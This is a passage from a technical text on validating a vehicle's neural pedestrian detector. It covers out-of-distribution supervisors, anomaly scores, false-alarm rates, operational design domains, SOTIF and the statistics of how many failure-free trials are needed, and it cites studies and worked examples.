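where *D*_in is the distribution behind the training images, *D*_out is some other distribution, and π is the share of OOD inputs. Developers have samples only from *D*_in. They know neither what *D*_out looks like nor how large π is.

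The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) distinguishes two types of change. **Semantic shift** means new kinds of object, such as a kangaroo shown to a network that sorts objects into people, cars and bicycles. **Covariate shift** means familiar objects in new conditions, such as a pedestrian in the first snow of the year or one filmed by a replacement camera that renders colours differently. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes, so a kangaroo in the snow is a shift along both.

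The two types call for different responses. None of the network's labels fits the kangaroo, so the software should not use any of them. The pedestrian in the snow still fits one of the labels, so the network should detect her. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that existing methods rely mostly on covariate shift, even though researchers intend them to detect semantic shift. Such a method could reject correct detections in snow and still fail to flag a kangaroo in ordinary light.

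Neither type has a sharp boundary. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test pictures of an image classifier in three steps. The classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. The training data do not determine at which step the pictures become OOD, so someone has to decide.

### Four separate properties

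An input can be outside the training distribution or outside the operational design domain (ODD). The network can also have low confidence in its output, or the output can be wrong. Each of these can happen without the others. Suppose the pedestrian detector's ODD covers only German roads, and all its training images come from Germany:

| Situation | Outside the training distribution? | Outside the ODD? | Low confidence? | Wrong output? |
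|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a village street just across the Austrian border, the detector finds a woman with a score of 0.93 | No | Yes | No | No |
| On a German high street, it finds a man in an inflatable dinosaur costume with a score of 0.91 | Yes | No | No | No |
| It finds a woman in the shade of a tree, like many in the training images, with a score of 0.52 | No | No | Yes | No |
| It reports a person with a score of 0.95, but the "person" is a reflection in a shop window | No | No | No | Yes |

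A car needs satellite navigation to detect that it has crossed a border if the streets on both sides look alike. A supervisor, which is a monitor that runs beside the network, might flag a person in a costume even though the network's detector has recognised the person correctly. If the detector is unsure about a woman standing in the shade, the software can check again in the next few frames. If the detector mistakes reflections for people, only tests with labelled images would show the error, because neither the image nor the detector's score is unusual.

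Real cases often combine these properties. If the detector gives the man in the costume a score of 0.04, the input is OOD, the output is wrong, and the confidence is arguably high, since 0.04 amounts to a firm "no person".

### How a supervisor works

A supervisor assigns each input an anomaly score *A*, which should be higher for unfamiliar inputs. Developers choose a threshold *t*. If *A* is below *t*, the software uses the network's output. Otherwise it rejects the output and switches to a fallback.

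Developers can set the threshold using only ordinary images, for example so that the supervisor rejects 5% of them. If they want the supervisor to catch 95% of OOD inputs, they need a sample of OOD inputs to set the threshold, and the 95% then applies only to inputs like those in the sample.

Yang and Wang (2025) distinguish three kinds of fallback in *Taming Silent Failures*. A fail-safe system moves to a state of minimal risk, for example by making a controlled stop. A fail-operational system switches to a backup, such as a simpler conventional program. A fail-degraded system continues with reduced performance. The car slows down, keeps a larger distance and alerts the driver to take over.

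For the emergency braking function, the mildest fallback is a message that the function is temporarily unavailable. Hard braking would be a poor choice because every false alarm would cause needless braking, which was rated ASIL C in the hazard analysis.

### Four anomaly scores

Before its last step, a classifier has one number *v*ⱼ for each class *j*, known as a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

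*P*ⱼ = e^(*v*ⱼ) ÷ Σᵢ e^(*v*ᵢ)

The **maximum softmax** score uses the probability of the most likely class:

*A* = 1 − maxⱼ *P*ⱼ

The **energy** score uses the logits directly:

*A* = −log Σᵢ e^(*v*ᵢ)

Suppose an ordinary image gives logits of 5, 1 and 0 for person, cyclist and background. The highest probability is 0.976, so the softmax score is 0.024, and the energy is −5.02. An unfamiliar image gives logits of 2, −2 and −3, each 3 lower than before. The softmax score is still 0.024, because it depends only on the differences between logits. The energy rises to −2.02, so a supervisor that uses energy could tell the two images apart.

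The **Mahalanobis distance** compares a list of features *z*, such as the activations in a late layer, with those of the training images. For each class *c*, developers calculate the mean μ_c and the covariance matrix *S*_c, which describes how the features vary and how they vary together. The score is

*A* = √((*z* − μ_c)ᵀ · *S*_c⁻¹ · (*z* − μ_c))

for the closest class or, in some versions, the predicted one. Suppose two uncorrelated features have means of 4 and 2 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The point (8, 2) is 4 units from the mean but has a score of only 2, because the first feature often varies that much. The point (4, 4) is 2 units away and has a score of 4. Range checks against bit flips also examine activations, but they look for absurd values instead of unusual combinations.

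The **reconstruction error** comes from an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image *x* into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it as *x̂*:

*A* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²

An autoencoder trained only on ordinary traffic should reconstruct an image of a kangaroo badly. However, a nearly uniform grey image of dense fog may be easy to reconstruct, so it could get a low anomaly score even though nobody could see a pedestrian in it.

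### AUROC and false positives

OOD researchers usually count a rejection as a positive. The true-positive rate (TPR) is then the share of OOD inputs that the supervisor rejects, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of ordinary inputs that it rejects. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises all thresholds at once. The curve plots the TPR against the FPR, and the area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ordinary one:

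AUROC = P(*A*(*x*_out) > *A*(*x*_in)) + ½ · P(*A*(*x*_out) = *A*(*x*_in))

If three ordinary images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and two OOD images score 0.5 and 0.9, the OOD image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Random scores would give 50%.

**FPR95** is the false-positive rate at the threshold *t*₉₅ where the supervisor rejects 95% of OOD inputs:

FPR95 = P(*A*(*x*_in) ≥ *t*₉₅)

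Some papers count ordinary inputs as the positive class instead. Their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the supervisor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs. FPR95 figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 frame in 1,000 is OOD, and the supervisor flags 95% of those and 5% of ordinary frames. The probability that an alarm is real is

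(0.95 · 0.001) ÷ (0.95 · 0.001 + 0.05 · 0.999) ≈ 0.019

so only about 2% of alarms are real. At 10 frames a second, the supervisor checks 36,000 frames an hour. About 36 of them are OOD, and it flags 34. It also flags about 1,800 ordinary frames, which is one false alarm every two seconds. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

One remedy is to require an alarm in three successive frames. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce them to about four or five an hour (0.05³ · 36,000). But successive frames look nearly the same, so the real number would be much higher.

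AUROC and FPR95 do not reveal this problem, because neither depends on how rare OOD inputs are. **Average precision** (AP) does, because it averages precision, the share of alarms that are real, over the thresholds. But AP reflects the mix of inputs in the test set, which may contain a far higher proportion of OOD inputs than real traffic does.

Yang and Wang ran a monitor through 100 ordinary scenarios in a driving simulator and recorded no false alarms. They calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% of scenarios at 95% confidence. At that rate, a car that met 50 such scenarios a day would average almost two false alarms daily.

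### The same supervisor beside different networks

Three studies by Henriksson, Berger and colleagues examine how supervisors perform with the networks they monitor. In the first, *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2021), a team that included engineers from Semcon and Volvo Cars trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained each classifier in three ways, with increasing measures against overfitting, meaning too close a fit to the training images.

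After every tenth pass through the training data, they tested two supervisors with out-of-distribution images from Tiny ImageNet, a more varied collection. One uses the maximum softmax score. The other, OpenMax, models the typical outputs for each class and adds an "unknown" class for outputs that fit none of them.

AUROC rose almost linearly with the network's accuracy. For the softmax supervisor paired with a DenseNet, accuracy increased from 89.8% to 94.6% across the three training methods, and AUROC increased from 82.4% to 87.5%. However, the supervisors missed more OOD images when paired with the most accurate versions of the network. Henriksson and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence caused by overfitting, and to some kinds of object appearing in both the in-distribution and OOD datasets.

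The follow-up study, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, used four networks, three supervisors and three OOD sets of 10,000 images each. The new supervisor, ODIN, makes a small change to each image that should affect ordinary images more than OOD ones. The table shows the AUROC and FPR95 of the softmax supervisor beside the most accurate version of each network:

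| Network | Tiny ImageNet | House numbers | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 87% / 57% | 95% / 13% | 99% / 3% |
| VGG16 | 85% / 60% | 89% / 31% | 33% / 98% |
| Wide ResNet-28 | 88% / 46% | 89% / 27% | 98% / 4% |
| Wide ResNet-40 | 86% / 58% | 90% / 28% | 84% / 24% |

When paired with VGG16, the supervisor did far worse than chance at detecting random noise. Noise produced stronger activations in that network than real photographs did, so it received lower anomaly scores. A developer who tested only with images of house numbers would have missed this failure.

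No supervisor was best across all datasets and networks. ODIN had the highest AUROC on Tiny ImageNet with all four networks, while the much simpler softmax score had the highest on house numbers with three of them. The team apparently chose the settings for ODIN and OpenMax by their average AUROC on these same OOD sets, which would make both results somewhat better than they would be on unknown inputs.

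Small changes to the network also had a large effect on AUROC. Among versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, it varied by as much as 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 20% on house numbers, and there was no way to tell from the training results which versions would score well. A developer who retrains the pedestrian detector therefore has to test its supervisor again, even if the detector's accuracy hasn't changed.

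### Pixels, objects and streets

A score for a whole image shows that something is unusual, but not where it is. Location matters because a car may not need to react to a kangaroo behind a fence, but it does need to react to a mattress in the lane. Pixel-level methods score each pixel to produce a map of the unfamiliar areas. Object-level methods group these pixels into separate objects, and the planning software can use each object's position and size to steer around it.

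*Detecting What Matters* (2025) gives the example of a detector that mistakes a heavy metal object in the middle of the lane for rubbish. A car might drive over rubbish, so mistaking an unknown object for a familiar one can be more dangerous than leaving it unlabelled. Pixel-level scoring also produces many false positives at the edges of objects, where networks are uncertain, according to the review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025).

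Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, tested a pixel-level supervisor on street scenes, using three pixel-labelling networks that others had trained on Cityscapes. For each pixel, the supervisor calculated the Mahalanobis distance between the network's output and the typical correct output for the predicted class, and rejected the pixel if the distance was too large.

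The team measured two quantities. Risk is 1 − IoU, where IoU (intersection over union) is the overlap between the predicted and the labelled area, divided by the total area they cover together. Coverage is the share of labelled pixels for which the supervisor still accepts a prediction. As an example of a safety requirement, they allowed at most 15% risk and demanded at least 50% coverage. These are the results for two of the networks:

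| Test images | PSPNet: IoU | PSPNet: coverage at 15% risk | DeepLab: IoU | DeepLab: coverage at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new cities | 82.5% | 99.2% | 81.0% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 72.8% | 86.2% | 74.7% | 93.5% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 59.4% | 0.3% | 68.8% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 46.9% | 0.1% | 57.5% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 45.1% | 0.2% | 57.3% | 0.1% |

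The supervisor could bring the risk down to the limit on Karlsruhe's streets by rejecting a modest share of pixels, but on the American and Israeli images it would have had to reject almost all of them. PSPNet was slightly better than DeepLab in the new Cityscapes cities but clearly worse everywhere else, so the network that generalised less well would have scored higher in a test on familiar data.

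Geography explains only part of the differences, because the datasets also differ in camera position and labelling rules. A2D2, for example, comes from the same country as Cityscapes but divides some classes more finely. The published coverage is also optimistic, because the team chose a separate threshold for each image, which a car could not do while driving. On several datasets, a stricter threshold increased PSPNet's risk because the supervisor removed correct pixels before wrong ones.

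High coverage also does not guarantee that the supervisor keeps the important pixels. A distant pedestrian 40 pixels tall and 15 wide occupies 600 of the two million pixels in a Cityscapes image, or about 0.03%. A supervisor could reject every such pedestrian and still have 99% coverage. Henriksson and colleagues add that rejecting a prediction does not remove the risk; it only signals that the prediction is uncertain and that the car should proceed with caution.

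Methods for finding unfamiliar objects have improved since then. *SAFe* (2026) describes two tests from SegmentMeIfYouCan, a common benchmark for camera images. AnomalyTrack has larger unfamiliar objects anywhere in the scene, and ObstacleTrack has small obstacles on the road. A second benchmark, OoDIS, adds labels for individual objects. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an area under the precision-recall curve (nearly identical to AP) of 92.8% and an FPR95 of 2.9% on AnomalyTrack. On Lost and Found, a benchmark of small obstacles on the road, its method has an AP of 75.0%, the highest in the paper's comparison.

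An FPR95 of 2.9% is excellent compared with the earlier studies, but it is a rate per pixel. In an image with two million ordinary pixels, the detector would wrongly flag 58,000 of them on average. Many of these may lie together or along edges, so software can filter some of them out, but the pixel-level rate does not measure how often the car would react to an object that isn't there.

For rare objects, AP is more informative than AUROC. For lidar, *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 99.5%, an FPR95 of 1.4% and an AP of 74.2% on the driving benchmark STU. A simpler variant in the same study had an AUROC of 94.5% but an AP of only 2.1%, which means that, averaged over the thresholds, about 98% of the points it flagged were false alarms. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) shows a similar gap between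 the two measures on Lost and Found, where its method raised AUROC only from 93.6% to 96.0% but the area under the precision-recall curve from 46.0% to 69.5%.

### Can a test represent the unknown?

Every result so far depends on OOD images that researchers chose in advance, and the unexpected inputs a car meets on the road may look quite different. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* criticises benchmarks for not specifying which type of shift they represent or how it relates to real use. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) argues that developers can measure a supervisor's false-alarm rate and compare supervisors with each other, but cannot determine an absolute detection rate, because no dataset represents everything outside the intended scope.

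Engineers can quantify some simpler checks. In the same paper's example, half of all out-of-scope cases occur because the car has left Germany, and the car detects this 99% of the time. That check alone catches 0.5 · 0.99, or 49.5%, of out-of-scope cases. The figure depends on the estimate that half the cases have this cause. Engineers can examine that estimate using travel data, but they cannot do the same for "all unfamiliar images". A cautious developer could count only these simpler checks in the safety argument and treat the image supervisor as an additional precaution.

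Fang and colleagues, extending a conference paper from 2022, ask whether OOD detection can work in general even with unlimited training data. They call it learnable if some training method satisfies

E[*R*(trained model) − *R*(best possible model)] ≤ ε(*n*), where ε(*n*) → 0 as *n* grows

for every mixture of ordinary and OOD inputs under consideration. Here *R* is the expected error on the mixture, and *n* is the number of training images, all of them ordinary.

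They prove that no method achieves this if *D*_out can be anything, because ordinary and OOD inputs may overlap. For example, a grey figure in dense fog could be a pedestrian or a scarecrow, which is OOD if the training data contain no scarecrows. Whether the supervisor should accept such images depends on how common scarecrows are, which the training images don't show.

Removing the overlap does not always make detection learnable. Detection remains unlearnable if the models have limited capacity, as measured by a finite VC dimension, can reject any given input, and can accept infinitely many inputs. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera technically meets this condition, because the number of possible images is finite even if it has fifteen million digits. But the guarantee describes what happens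 as training data grow without limit, and Fang and colleagues show that it requires models of enormous capacity.

These theorems do not prove that a given supervisor will fail on a given road. Fang and colleagues also prove positive results under narrower conditions, for instance when OOD images clearly differ from the training images in both content and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability, though some remain negative even when the in-distribution and OOD data do not overlap. In practice, no one can support the unqualified claim that a supervisor detects unknown inputs, so developers have to state which kinds of unfamiliar input they mean.

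### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs?

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should detect the network's mistakes instead of unfamiliar inputs. They define the scope of a network *f* as the set of inputs for which it is right,

*D*_f = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = correct answer for *x*}

and want the monitor to reject everything outside it. An OOD detector makes two kinds of error by this standard. It rejects correct outputs for unfamiliar inputs, such as the man in the dinosaur costume, and it accepts wrong outputs for familiar ones, such as the reflection in the shop window.

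They tested how much this matters on 27 OOD sets with two networks for each, 54 combinations in all. Because they knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector. When the OOD images came from entirely new classes, so that the network misclassified every one of them, this detector still caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. It caught an even smaller share when the OOD images were altered versions of familiar ones.

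In traffic, the share would probably be far lower, because ordinary frames are much more common there than in these test sets. If 1,000 of a million frames are OOD, and the network is wrong on all of them and on 1% of the rest, it makes 1,000 errors on OOD frames and 9,990 on ordinary ones. A perfect OOD detector would then catch about 9% of all errors.

Switching the target from OOD inputs to the network's errors is easy, because most OOD methods can detect errors without modification and labelled test images show where the network is wrong. Guérin and colleagues also suggest fitting the monitor without the training images that the network misclassifies. For one simple monitor, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% without more false alarms among its rejections. Later work has also adopted errors as the target. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study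 on choosing thresholds, counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions, whether or not the inputs are OOD. In aviation, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for errors.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks whether an image activates the internal features on which the network's output normally depends. If those features are absent, the software should discard the output, even if the image looks ordinary and the network's confidence score is high. In a pedestrian detector, such a check might catch a detection based on a zebra crossing rather than a person.

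The argument for targeting errors is convincing where labelled images exist, but developers can measure error detection, like OOD detection, only on images they have, so its performance on unknown inputs remains uncertain. An OOD supervisor can also warn that a network's test results may no longer apply. Those results apply to inputs like the ones tested, so when an input is very different, there is little evidence to support even a correct output.

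### The supervisor needs tests of its own

A supervisor is a safety mechanism, and it can fail for the same three reasons as the network. It may run exactly as built and still accept an unfamiliar input such as the kangaroo. A programmer may reverse the comparison with the threshold. A hardware fault may leave its output stuck at "accept", a latent fault that nobody would notice until the car encountered an unfamiliar input. Developers therefore have to give the supervisor its own requirements, measure the code coverage of its tests and inject faults into it. They also have to repeat the OOD tests on the 8-bit version of the network that runs in the car, because rounding changes the logits.

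Softmax and energy scores are computed from the network's own logits, so a corrupted weight can distort both the network's output and the out-of-distribution warning. An autoencoder with its own weights avoids this problem, but it still depends on the same camera as the network and may run on the same chip.

A good result for a monitor does not verify the network it monitors, as a test by Yang and Wang shows. Their test used a monitor that applies a rule to the outputs of a pedestrian detector rather than measuring how unfamiliar the inputs are. The rule is that once the detector has classified an object within 30 metres as a pedestrian, it must keep detecting that object with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 simulated scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector violated the safety requirement in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of these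 failures.

In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the rule did not cover this error. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that no true pedestrian may be labelled "statue". A simulator can check this rule, but a car cannot, because it would first have to know that the object was a pedestrian. The 94% detection rate also measures only the monitor's performance. The detector still failed in 31 of the 100 scenarios, and whether a pedestrian would have survived the 29 detected failures depends on what the car did after the alarm.

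## Validation against the operational design domain

A supervisor can flag an unusual image, but developers still have to show that the detector is good enough for the roads, weather and people the car will encounter. To do that, they have to specify those conditions.

### Writing down the operating conditions

SAE J3016 defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system is designed to function. These include limits on weather, geography and time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. Emergency braking falls outside J3016's levels of driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment, but engineers can describe its operating conditions in the same way. ISO 34503 (2023) sorts such conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements (other road users and the car's own motion).

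*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The driver may look away but must take over when asked. If the driver doesn't respond, the car stops in its lane. The paper's simplified ODD includes day, night and tunnels, but excludes rain and construction sites.

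An ODD for the pedestrian detector might look like this:

| Group | Attribute | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Roads | Paved public roads in Germany | Unpaved tracks, construction sites |
| Environment | Light | Day, dusk, and night with headlamps on | Low sun straight ahead |
| Environment | Rain and snow | Rain up to 5 mm an hour | Heavier rain, any snowfall |
| Environment | Visibility | At least 100 metres | Less than 100 metres |
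| Dynamic | Car's own speed | 10 to 80 km/h | Slower or faster |
| Dynamic | People | Adults and children, on foot, in wheelchairs or pushchairs, in any posture | None |

The last row has no exclusions because a developer can switch the function off in heavy rain but cannot keep wheelchair users off the road.

Werling and colleagues note that changing the product definition, for instance by excluding an operating condition, usually reduces risk more than any other measure. It also makes the product less useful. For example, if emergency braking switches off when the sun is low, drivers lose its help when they can hardly see either.

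An exclusion also works only if the car can detect when it applies. A rain sensor and a map can check two of the rows above. A car with a single camera has to judge visibility using the same camera that the fog impairs.

Developers then turn each row into requirements for data and tests. For rain at night, a data requirement might be labelled images from at least 300 separate encounters with pedestrians in 1 to 5 mm of rain an hour, recorded with several cars in several towns. In a matching track test, a dummy in dark clothing might cross an unlit road under sprinklers set to 5 mm an hour while the car approaches at 50 km/h. Developers also need tests just outside the limit to check that the function switches off and tells the driver.

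### Known and unknown hazards

SOTIF divides driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1: an adult crosses in daylight and the car brakes | Area 4: an unlisted situation that the car would handle |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2: low sun hides a pedestrian | Area 3: an unlisted situation in which the car would fail |

Developers test area 2 to measure its risk, then reduce the risk by improving the system or restricting the ODD. They explore area 3 through long test drives, simulation and expert analysis so that they can identify its scenarios and deal with them.

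A **triggering condition** is a condition in a scenario that exposes a weakness of the system and leads to hazardous behaviour. For example, when low sun reflects off a wet road, the range of brightness can exceed what the camera can capture, so the detector gives a pedestrian a score of only 0.2 and the car does not brake. The failure also depends on the camera, since one with a wider brightness range might still show the pedestrian clearly.

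Werling and colleagues prefer the term "influence factor" because a triggering condition suggests a yes-or-no event, while many influences are a matter of degree. A detector may find people at 60 metres in dry air, 45 metres in light rain and 25 metres in heavy rain. Whether 25 metres is hazardous depends on the car's speed and the road's grip, which rain also reduces.

### Coverage of conditions

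Condition coverage is the counterpart of code coverage for operating conditions. For combinations of *t* attributes, it is

*C*ₜ = |{*t*-way combinations of values that some test contains}| ÷ |{all possible *t*-way combinations}|

The coverage denominator counts only possible combinations of conditions, so it excludes rain in a tunnel, for example. Engineers can understand what an untested combination means, unlike an inactive neuron. If no test combines "child" and "night", the team knows to add tests with a child at night.

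Suppose the ODD has ten attributes with five values each, and every combination is possible. There are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, full combinations, but a few dozen tests can cover every pair of values from different attributes. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125. One test covers 45 of these, so at least 25 tests are necessary. Because 25 tests are enough for at most six such attributes, ten attributes need more.

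Pairwise tests leave out most combinations of three or more values. The ten attributes have 120 · 125 = 15,000 three-way combinations, and 40 tests can cover at most 40 · 120 = 4,800 of them, or 32%. A detector that finds people when any two of night, rain and dark clothing occur together may still miss someone when all three do. Pairwise testing suits conventional software because many bugs depend on only one or two settings. To know whether it suits a detector, the team has to measure how the detector's weaknesses combine.

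One test per combination is also far too few. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% for every pair of values, the team needs about 300 independent successes for each pair, and therefore at least 25 · 300 = 7,500 tests. The same evidence for all three-way combinations takes at least 37,500 tests, and for all full combinations it takes almost three billion.

Adding tests does not fix vague or missing labels. "Rain" can mean fine drizzle, drops that blur part of the windscreen, spray from a lorry or headlamps reflected in a puddle. A limit of 5 mm an hour is more precise, but it doesn't specify where the drops land or whether the wiper has just passed. Ten images labelled "rain, night, adult" may all come from one street and one camera. Condition coverage counts only the attributes that somebody listed. If nobody listed dirt on the windscreen, the team can reach 100% without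 testing a dirty windscreen, much as code coverage cannot reveal that a program lacks a necessary limit.

### Finding out which conditions matter

Experiments can help developers decide which attributes deserve the most tests. Werling and colleagues work through an example in which a car stands partly in the lane and a sensor has to detect it early enough. They consider four influences: the stopped car's offset from the approaching car, the stopped car's angle, the approaching car's speed, and rain. Each has a low value, coded −1, and a high value, coded +1.

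In the simplest design, engineers change one influence at a time and keep the others at their low settings. They test each of the five resulting combinations 20 times, for 100 tests. This design identifies offset and speed as important, but not the angle. A factorial design tests all 2⁴ = 16 combinations six times each, for 96 tests. It also shows that the angle matters and that the angle's effect depends on speed. Its confidence intervals are about a third narrower.

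The data came from a formula instead of a real sensor, so the reason is easy to see. The detection distance, in arbitrary units, was

*y* = 3 + *x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₃ − 2*x*₂*x*₃ + random noise

where *x*₁ is the offset, *x*₂ the angle and *x*₃ the speed. At low speed, *x*₃ is −1, and the two terms containing the angle cancel out. At high speed they add up to −4*x*₂, so turning the stopped car from the low to the high angle shortens the detection distance by 8 units. The one-at-a-time design varied the angle only at low speed, where it has no effect.

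When there are many influences, there are too many combinations to test, even with only two values for each. Werling and colleagues then rely on the common observation that a few influences and simple interactions usually explain most of the variation. This assumption is reasonable for the distance at which a sensor detects a car, but less secure for a network that may have learned to associate people with zebra crossings, because no one would think to include crossings among the influences.

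### How many tests without a failure?

If a detector has no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, because (1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ is close to 0.05. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% therefore requires about 300 independent cases without a miss, and showing that the failure rate is below one in a million requires about 3 million independent trials without a failure. With one failure the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and with two to about 6.3/*n*.

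A camera that takes thirty images a second records 3 million frames in about 28 hours, but these are not 3 million independent trials, because successive frames are so alike. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is

*n*_eff = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) · *r*)

where *m* is the number of frames in each encounter and *r* is the correlation between their results. With 180 frames per encounter (six seconds) and a correlation of 0.9, 3 million frames count as only about 18,500 trials. The bound is then about one in 6,200 instead of one in a million. Even separate encounters on one drive share the weather, the town and the camera, so the true number may be lower still.

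The validation trials also have to be new to the developers. Werling and colleagues recommend restricting the development team's access to the validation data so that it doesn't influence the design, even indirectly.

In the best-known calculation of this kind, published in 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND estimated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to do this. A million customers' cars, each driving 30 miles a day, would cover the distance in about nine days, but customers would already be using the system. The count would also have to restart after a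 major retraining.

### Testing the parts instead of the whole

Werling and colleagues call the attempt to prove safety by mileage alone the "approval trap". Their alternative is to divide the risk among scenarios and estimate the failure rate of each component separately. The rate of injury from a scenario is

λ = λ_s · *p*_b · *p*_c · *p*_i

where λ_s is how often the scenario occurs, *p*_b the probability that the system behaves dangerously in it, *p*_c the probability that this causes a collision, and *p*_i the probability that the collision causes the injury. In their example of the partly blocked lane, the scenario occurs once in 50 hours, a collision is certain if the system does nothing, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the developers allow one death per billion hours from this scenario, the system may fail in at most

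*p*_b = 10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 · 1 · 0.1) = 5 · 10⁻⁷

or one case in two million. (Werling and colleagues chose their figures to explain the method, so none describes BMW's actual system.)

They estimate failure probabilities as (failures + 1) ÷ (trials + 2). This is the average of all possible failure rates, weighted by how well each fits the data, assuming every rate was equally likely beforehand. An estimate of one in two million takes about 2 million trials without a failure, but there is still a 37% probability that the true rate is higher. A 95% upper bound of one in two million would take 6 million trials without a failure. Both numbers are far more than a team could run on a test track.

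The number falls sharply if three different sensors watch the road and the car brakes when at least two detect an obstacle. In another of their examples, the sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters, so their estimated failure probabilities are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two sensors fail together is

*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 · 10⁻⁵

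To reach the same estimate by testing the whole system, engineers would need roughly 100,000 encounters without a failure.

Nearly all of this saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that a shared cause makes two sensors fail together in one encounter in 10,000. The system's failure probability then rises about tenfold, from 0.000011 to about 0.00011, but there is a 90% chance that no such case appears in 1,000 encounters. Werling and colleagues give examples of shared causes, such as stationary objects that radar and lidar both struggle to separate from the background. They model the shared influences they can identify, but admit that it is hard to estimate how strongly rare failures depend on each other.

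The pedestrian detector in the running example has a single camera, so it cannot use this method. Its developers rely instead on an attentive driver, which lowers the performance they have to demonstrate. For a lane-keeping assistant with limited steering force, Werling and colleagues suggest that one failure in 1,000 hours might be acceptable. About 3,000 hours of representative driving without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that. The lower requirement is not justified if drivers stop paying attention because the system usually works.

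### Can a set of images represent traffic?

All of these calculations assume that the test cases resemble real traffic. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that developers usually cannot show this for images. Dataset creators typically choose categories, such as "pedestrian at night", and fill each one with the images they can get. Survey researchers call this quota sampling. The selection within each category is not random, because images from some places, cameras and lighting conditions are easier to get than others. Adding more categories doesn't make the selection within them random.

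Let *N* be the number of images the network could meet and *n* the number in the test set. The expected squared difference between the measured accuracy and the true accuracy is

MSE = E[ρ²] · ((*N* − 1)/*n*) · (1 − *n*/*N*) · σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the results over all images, which is at most 1/4 when each answer is either right or wrong, and ρ is the correlation between whether an image is in the test set and whether the network gets it right. In a random sample, ρ² averages 1/(*N* − 1), so the error is about σ²/*n* and shrinks as the test set grows. Without random selection, the best general upper limit on the error is about σ², however many images the developer adds. The developer can't calculate ρ from the sample alone, because that would require the true accuracy.

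Goldman and Tsotsos illustrate the problem with a correlation of 0.1. At that correlation, a test set containing half of all possible images would be only as accurate as a random sample of 100, with an expected error of up to five percentage points. They conclude that a developer would need to collect at least half of all possible images to be confident of that accuracy.

This conclusion is much weaker than the rest of their argument. They took the value of 0.1 from the social sciences, where it counts as small, and they acknowledge that no one knows what counts as small for images. When *N* is enormous, a correlation of 0.1 is impossible for any realistic test set. If there are 10²⁰ possible images, the test set has a million, and the true accuracy is 90%, a correlation of less than 2 × 10⁻⁸ would make the measured accuracy wrong by five points. The formula therefore shows that a very slight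 preference for easy images can distort the measured accuracy and that a larger test set doesn't prevent this, but it doesn't show that developers need half of all images.

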